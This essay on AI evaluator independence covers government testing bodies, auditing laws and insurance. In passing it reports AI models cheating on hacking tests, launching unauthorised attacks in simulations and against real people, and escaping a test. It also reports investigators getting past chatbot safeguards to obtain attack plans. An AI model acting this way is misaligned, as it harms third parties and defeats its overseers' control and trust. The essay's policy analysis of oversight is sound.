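There is also no good comparison group. METR's list of its risk assessments, from before the November reports, contains 22 items, 19 of which METR marks as partnerships with companies. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. If METR had been harsher in those three, the reason might be its distance from the developers, but it might equally be differences in the models or in how much METR could see.

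The Hugging Face transcripts would allow a fairer comparison, because they are a fixed record that a second team could examine. OpenAI could give them to investigators who don't receive free access to its models or expect to work with it again. If that team answered the same seven questions before reading METR's report, any difference in the findings or their tone would suggest how much METR's relationship with OpenAI had mattered.

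## Government evaluators of AI

Taxpayers fund the government bodies that evaluate AI, so a developer cannot cut off their funding. But in Britain and the United States, these bodies need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. They also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons for wanting a result published or withheld. The three main bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office.

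| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand access | None | Relies on voluntary agreements | Yes, with fines, since 2 August 2026 |
| Public money | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised in October 2026 | $10 million a year | EU budget |
| Senior people | Early leaders came from DeepMind and Oxford | No permanent director since July 2026 | Outside experts must be independent of AI providers |
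| Agreements with developers | Voluntary partnerships, including with Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Not needed for access |
| Publication | AISI publishes often, sometimes at the Prime Minister's request | The White House told it to stop in June 2026 | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |

### The United Kingdom

AISI published several findings in 2026 that developers are unlikely to have welcomed. In February it described an automated way of getting past the safeguards on the best-defended models. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra more than three weeks before, so the first customers had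 to decide without this result whether to use it. AISI may have needed the time, so the gap does not show that anyone delayed publication.

AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found models had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 19 instances during its tests. AISI named the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it knew of no real-world harm. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' own filters, and he found the result entirely unsurprising.

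According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI then tightened its rules on internet access and added monitoring that can stop a model as it acts. In October it published a second study on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. This is some evidence of candour, but AISI had already worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the people affected, so the incident might have become public anyway.

An institute's publications don't show what it has held back. AISI also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It published a study carried out with Anthropic in October 2025, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Its critical findings show that these ties have not silenced it, but it may still have softened some of what it published.

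Members of Parliament stress AISI's legal weakness. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, states that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could therefore refuse it early access next time, as it could with METR.

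In October the British government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers may be hard to enforce, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

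AISI is part of the government, so its freedom to publish depends partly on ministers. The clearest case of political involvement so far in 2026 has led to more disclosure. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says that Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. The letter, dated 29 November, came out the next day. A prime minister less worried about AI, or more worried about offending its developers, could have kept it private.

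### The United States

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an order from President Biden. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. That autumn it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the British body published both results before the end of the year.

President Trump repealed Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, and in June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* says its main role stayed more or less the same. It would still test models, work on voluntary standards and deal with industry on the government's behalf. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)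 reports two changes of purpose. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The second task can conflict with evaluation. If CAISI found an American model dangerous, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

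On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement also says that developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

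CAISI's leadership has changed quickly. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its predecessor institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career in government science, including at the Department of Energy and the Office of Naval Research. Fall left after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over as acting director.

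As the SEC's reviews suggest, a recent job at Anthropic is a good reason to keep someone away from evaluations of Anthropic's models. But Burns could have recused himself from those evaluations and still supervised tests of four other developers' models. Some officials thought his removal had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with any conflict of interest.

### The halt to publication

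In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted security officials to have more say over testing. The White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

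Despite the halt, AISI's list of publications for July includes a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability, a result that neither the White House nor American developers had much reason to dislike. NDTV names two other models whose assessments CAISI had published by July, and both are Chinese. If a government publishes mainly its evaluators' findings about foreign models, accurate reports may still mislead the public about which models are risky.

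In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which relied on two anonymous former officials, reported in November that publication had not resumed and that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. By then the government had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

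Outsiders cannot see the government's standard for judging models either. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the administration has an unpublished framework for deciding which advanced models developers may release. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages of records, which Marcus thinks revealed very little of it. He is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but outsiders cannot check whether an evaluator applied a secret standard strictly.

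### Political pressure or capture

Carpenter and Moss would not count the halt as capture without evidence that the AI industry sought it, and the reporting suggests that at least one large developer wanted the opposite. OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and should keep its powers, and publicly called for it to get more money and responsibilities. The White House also showed that it was willing to hurt a leading developer when it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, citing national security.

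OpenAI already had a working relationship with CAISI, whereas the security officials who wanted to take over might have delayed OpenAI's releases. A developer would sensibly prefer the inspector it knows, whether that inspector was lenient or merely competent and predictable, so OpenAI's support does not show that CAISI was strict.

Industry may also have influenced CAISI in other ways. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. AP quotes critics who fear that closer White House control could lead officials to mute findings out of deference to technology companies. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that the 2025 name change turned the body towards industry and away from academics and civil society groups. She cites its role as industry's main point of contact, and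 notes that officials had already replaced a planned working group on society and technology with one on safety and security. This evidence shows who gained from the change but does not establish that companies brought it about.

The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a model is safe. CAISI's evaluators can have no fear of developers and still be unable to tell the public what they found. But the remedies differ, since a ban on taking jobs with developers would not have kept CAISI's reports public, while a law requiring publication might have.

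Another American body, GAO, avoided both kinds of pressure. It works for Congress, and in spring 2026 it tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. All four resisted at first, but investigators got round their safeguards in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers did not know about the tests, so they had no chance to negotiate the terms.

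The companies replied in writing before GAO released the report on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* says that GAO accepted Anthropic's points that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the products. Comments from an inspected firm can evidently improve a report when the firm has no power to change it. But GAO could run covert tests only on products already on sale, so this method cannot cover models that developers have not released.

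### The European Union

The European Commission is the only one of the three that can compel a developer to cooperate. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

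Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million, which could still be less than it would lose by delaying an important model. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market may therefore worry developers more than the fine.

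The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. They must have suitable expertise, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work objectively. The Commission can choose them from a scientific panel, whose members must also publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

These rules are stricter than anything the developers have agreed to for embedded evaluators, but a lot depends on what "independent" means. Article 68 sets the criteria but doesn't specify whether, for example, METR's free use of developers' models counts as a tie to them. A strict reading would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

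Before it could fine anyone, the AI Office worked mainly on rules and guidance. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties. Most leading American developers signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still binds the company. Providers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. After a few months, it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its new powers firmly or hesitate, as the New York Fed did with its ample legal power over Goldman Sachs.

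### Are government evaluators less competent?

AISI's record is evidence that governments can attract enough skilled staff to evaluate AI, though people who prefer private evaluators often assume they cannot. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers and was planning an office in San Francisco, close to the leading developers. It also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

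AISI's tests are detailed enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert tasks 71.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The incident with Mythos 5 shows that AISI was worse at containing models than at measuring them. That is a serious fault in a body that tests dangerous abilities, but it is no reason to think the private sector is more careful, since OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test in July.

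AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. METR raised commitments of seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in June that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. This is useful evidence of how a developer saw CAISI, although OpenAI was lobbying for its survival at the time. CAISI may have lost some of that ability since then, with two directors gone in three months and other staff leaving.

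A government can choose to fund competent evaluators. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the British government promised AISI another £120 million. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if it carried out the most critical AI audits itself. They acknowledge that this estimate is rough, because it scales the staffing of other regulators to the size of the AI industry. If CAISI had 200 staff, its whole budget would come to $50,000 per person, with nothing left for computers.

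### Which audits should be public

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should do some AI audits and leave others to private firms. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where a failure could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was difficult and where auditors had to see sensitive information. They did less where there were too many products for an agency to check, as with radio devices. This is less of an obstacle for the most advanced AI models, because only a few companies build them.

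From this they derive a procedure. One asks how critical an audit is, then who has the skills, staff and access to do it efficiently, and chooses the auditor accordingly. Applied to AI, it gives roughly this division:

| Audit | Suggested auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | The results could help attackers, and there is no standard method |
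| Standard tests that need only a model's answers | Private firms under public oversight | They are cheaper to repeat and reveal less |
| Reviews of a company's management and most of its security | Private firms under public oversight | Auditors already do similar work in other industries |

Experts whom the government appoints and pays are an intermediate option, similar to the auditors under Gujarat's new system.

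Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the audits were, so the comparison shows how governments have divided the work but not whether the division succeeded. Aircraft certification is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees carried out much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

Secrecy is also a limited argument for public auditors. Security clearances and classified facilities let governments handle a finding that would help someone build a weapon, but officials can use the same secrecy to bury a finding that is merely embarrassing. CAISI's reports stopped in the name of national security. METR, which is not a government body, could at least announce in November that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence.

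The Commons committee would instead separate testing from enforcement. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training and block a release. AISI would remain a technical adviser. Developers might then keep confiding in AISI, as airlines did in the reporting programmes that Reiss admires. But they would confide less if they expected AISI to pass everything to the regulator, so the law would have to specify what AISI must pass on.

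## Rules meant to keep AI auditors independent

American laws and bills on AI auditing mostly let developers choose their own auditors, although the best evidence from other industries supports having someone else choose. They rely more on other safeguards, such as limits on shareholdings and job offers. Many safeguards also reduce the number of people allowed to do the work, which is a serious drawback in a field of a few dozen organisations.

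### Choosing and paying the auditor

If an outside body assigns auditors, a developer cannot choose a lenient one or threaten to hire someone else next time. In Gujarat, random assignment combined with central payment and repeat checks cut false passes by about four-fifths, but nobody has tested assignment alone. Assignment works less well when few organisations are qualified. If only three can evaluate a leading developer, the developer can stay on good terms with all of them, so it will already have a good relationship with whichever one is assigned.

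Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

Pooled payment removes the developer's control over the auditor's fee, and it requires money rather than scarce experts. Alone, it would probably help only a little, since the source of payment made a modest difference in the factory audits, and the advisers in Moore and colleagues' study favoured their clients even on a fixed fee. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. A legal duty to contribute would be safer than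 voluntary contributions, which developers that disliked the assessors could cut together.

### Repeat checks and rotation

A repeat check can expose an auditor who skipped a test as well as one who hid the result. The evidence again comes mainly from Gujarat, where reported pollution jumped once auditors' pay depended on matching a second team's readings. Repeating a whole evaluation would take twice the staff, but the Gujarat teams repeated only a fifth of the readings. If six evaluators work for four months, repeating a fifth of their work would take about five more person-months, plus the time the second team needs to learn the system.

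In a small field, a second team that checks the first team's audit may not want to embarrass it. Two organisations that take turns checking each other have a reason to be lenient. A government body such as AISI would be a better second team, provided the developer's contract allows it access.

Rotation is meant to keep inspectors from befriending the people they inspect or becoming inattentive. Inspectors new to a site recorded more violations in Florida restaurants and, by a smaller margin, in factories. Staff at the US nuclear regulator cautiously credited relocation with keeping inspectors objective. But auditors in Gujarat hid most violations even though rotation was compulsory.

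Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. If three organisations were qualified and each served a three-year term, each would return to the same developer after six years away, and would know this when writing its last report. Rotation also loses knowledge. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's research changed several times in 11 weeks as it learned more, and a new team would have to start again. Replacing a few team members at a time would preserve more of that knowledge.

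### Jobs, shares and other business

Cooling-off periods before and after an audit guard against auditors favoring a former employer or a company they hope will hire them. The evidence for a cooling-off period before an audit is fairly good. SEC accountants missed more errors in accounts that a former employer had audited, and the bias was strongest in their first three to five years at the agency. The evidence on later jobs is mixed, although SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after the rules on their future employment became stricter.

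A cooling-off period that bars a developer's recent employees from evaluating it excludes people who know its systems best. A cooling-off period after an assignment may discourage people from becoming evaluators. Developers employ so many people with the same skills that an evaluator who could not work for any developer for two years would be giving up much of the job market.

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI developer has a direct financial interest in writing a reassuring report. If she owns $5 million in shares and a critical report would cut their price by 5%, publishing it would cost her $250,000. No study has measured this effect among AI evaluators, but the incentive is clear enough that a ban on owning shares needs less proof than most rules. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time, so a ban may exclude them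 from evaluation work for longer than a cooling-off period would.

Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen to show the danger of auditors doing other business with the companies they audit. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. One scandal cannot show how much the consulting fees mattered compared with the audit fees. A ban on other business would exclude few individual experts, but it could exclude large firms such as Accenture, which have the money to train new experts.

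### How exclusions shrink the pool

Suppose 120 people in the world have the skills to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and four developers each need a team of six. These numbers are invented. A strict rule could exclude people with ties to the developer they would evaluate, or people with ties to any of the four.

| Rules applied so far | People left if only ties to this developer count | People left if ties to any of the four count |
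|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| No shares | 90 | 65 |
| No employment in the past two years | 84 | 55 |
| No current contract | 54 | 20 |

The narrower rule would exclude 30 of the 120 people in the pool because they own shares in the developer. Another 24 people worked there recently, but 18 of them also own shares, so the employment rule would exclude only six more. The contract rule applies to 40 people, ten of whom are already excluded, so it would exclude another 30. That leaves 54 people, more than enough for a team of six. The broader rule would leave only 20, and the four developers need 24.

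The employment rule excludes few additional people because most recent employees still own shares. The contract rule excludes the most, but a common fund would make it largely unnecessary because evaluators would have contracts with the fund instead of the developers. Without the contract rule, 84 people would be eligible under the narrower rule and 55 under the broader one. Paying evaluators from a common fund could therefore both protect their independence and enlarge the pool.

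A count of people also doesn't measure their skills. The last 20 might include nobody who understands biological weapons, or nobody who has seen how a developer trains a model.

### Training, publication and outside groups

Training is the only one of these safeguards that directly increases the number of qualified people. It mainly improves an inspector's chance of finding problems, as it seems to have done in the factory audits. It may also strengthen professional identity, which made accountants less inclined to side with a client in Bauer's experiments. However, training takes time, and developers have much of the knowledge trainees need. If developers did most of the teaching, new evaluators could also learn the developers' view of which risks are acceptable.

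An evaluator's right to publish prevents a developer from suppressing findings. METR used this right in November to say that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The evidence for the rule comes from cases like this one, not controlled comparisons, and the rule doesn't help when an evaluator prefers to stay silent. It requires no extra experts, but developers risk losing trade secrets and may volunteer less information as a result.

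Tripartism would give a public-interest group the same information as the overseer. The support for it is mostly theoretical, and a capable group would also have to recruit from the same 120 people. It would need fewer of them if it read the evaluators' full reports and could question the authors but ran no tests of its own.

### American state laws

California adopted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first creates a public register of auditors (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits needed to comply with California law. METR's study of accelerating research at Anthropic would probably not count as such an audit, since it did not test compliance with any law.

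AB 1405 forbids auditors from reviewing their own work or auditing a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not count. Auditors also cannot use anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. At the SEC, the bias towards former employers lasted much longer than 12 months.

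Under AB 1405, an individual auditor may not seek or discuss a job with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this rule, so an auditor can start job talks as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules do not have to meet AB 1405's separate independence requirements.

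The auditor must give the client a report that describes any important gaps in access and keep the supporting evidence for ten years. These records could help the state investigate a suspicious audit later, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

The second Californian law, SB 813, requires the state to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks (final text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The organisation must also be operationally independent of the developer.

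SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. An earlier draft would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but under the final version an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Those engineers will know where a proposed test would fail, but they also give industry influence over the standard.

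*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's SB 315, signed on 6 July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the requirement starts in January 2028, and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The summary lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

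New York's amended RAISE Act relies on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. It does not include the independent audit that Illinois requires. A bill in the New York State Senate would require developers to hire a verifier each year and bar them from choosing their own affiliates.

### The federal bill

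Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would create two kinds of audit (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). For the first, every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but not according to the result, and would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

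When an auditor checks a developer against its own framework, the developer has written the standard, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. In the second kind of audit, the auditor judges whether the framework and other precautions are adequate. This audit applies to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

These developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says each developer could choose which licensed verifier to hire. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so officials would receive its conclusions even if the developer disliked them.

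A verifier could lose its licence if a developer it had assessed failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This resembles the returnable payment in Bova and colleagues' model because the verifier loses something valuable if it misses an unsafe company. But disasters are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for many years. If there were only two or three verifiers, officials might also hesitate to put one out of business.

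Under the bill, GAO would report to Congress every year on the verifiers' independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for third-party auditing of catastrophic risks. The summary lists the Illinois and New York laws among those the bill targets. If the bill passed, a weak federal rule on choosing auditors could therefore prevent a state from trying a stronger one.

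### The European code and the White House accord

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer needs an independent outside assessment unless its model is similar to another that is already known to be safe enough, or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic in a field with few experts, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard. If the Commission distrusts the result, it can still appoint its own experts under the AI Act.

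The White House accord of 29 September has less detail than any of these laws. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing.

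The board committee could still be useful, because independent directors, like some nursing home owners, may want to hear what managers have not told them. But directors also have a duty to the company's shareholders, and the accord does not guarantee that the public will see anything.

The provisions compare as follows:

| Instrument | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
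| California AB 1405 | Client, from registered auditors | Client may pay a reasonable fee | No duty to publish; the client gets the report |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants a verifier | Developer may pay market rates | No duty to publish findings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | Not applicable | Developer discloses its own assessments |
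| EU Code of Practice | Developer | No common fund | Developer passes available reports to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Verifier reports to the government and developer |
| White House accord | Company | Not specified | Not specified; the board committee gets reports |

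The rules on payment mostly prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result. Few developers would write such a fee into a contract, because auditors already know that a harsh report may lose them the next one. The Gujarat factories got false passes without offering bonuses for them.

### Standards from the evaluators

The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can provide. At the first level, which represents the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors need more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal recommends the first level for advanced AI in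 general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

The levels grade the evidence behind a conclusion, so they mainly reflect how likely an auditor is to find a problem. An auditor with excellent access could still conceal one to please a future employer. The proposal therefore adds rules on independence, including cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between industry and auditing, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. It also calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

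One proposal recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would also need rules on its own staff's careers, since accounting firms have hired people from the American body after it criticised them. The proposal suggests that auditors subcontract or form consortia to cope with the shortage of experts. This would help them cover more subjects but also create more business ties between organisations that might later have to check each other.

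Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, although it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. They know from experience what developers withhold. Their interests are mixed, because compulsory audits would bring them work but they would also be bound by the rules.

The main weakness of AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, is that it does not bind developers, as SecureBio's short examination of Astra illustrates. AEF-1 could still strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. An evaluator that refuses poor terms alone loses the work to another, but a developer would struggle to replace all of them if they refused together.

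### Making insurers bear the risk

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* rejects arrangements in which developers select and pay their verifiers. It criticizes the FRONTIER Act and a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help developers in court. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a developer's safety.

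Suppose an insurance policy covers $1 billion of damage, and the chance of a claim that large is 1% a year for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year for the careful developer and $50 million for the careless one. If the insurer mistakes the careless developer for the careful one and charges it an annual premium of $12 million, it will lose $38 million a year on average. A verifier that makes the same mistake still collects its fee. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to hire strict inspectors, and the developer has a reason to let them in if a good report lowers its premium.

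Tying insurance to inspection has a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into TÜV, which now tests products from cars to medical devices. They think cheaper insurance could reward AI developers for undergoing credible assessments, but they warn that AI's risks are systemic and global, unlike most car accidents. Insurance also depends on strong liability laws, because an insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible.

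An insurer also has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a disaster that far exceeds the policy limit than on preventing one that just reaches it. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Raising the limit would help only if insurers had enough capital to pay.

Some insurers seem reluctant to take on this role. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions their requests for exclusions and urges governments to settle them quickly. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could shop for a lenient insurer much as it might for a lenient auditor. Bad judgement would eventually cost the insurer money, but if serious accidents are rare, it could collect premiums for years before paying a claim.

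Insurers would also need expert assessors and would have to recruit them from the same small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, as a contributor from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. An insurer would have more reason than a verifier to listen to bad news from its assessors but less reason to publish it, so the public might learn only that a developer had insurance.
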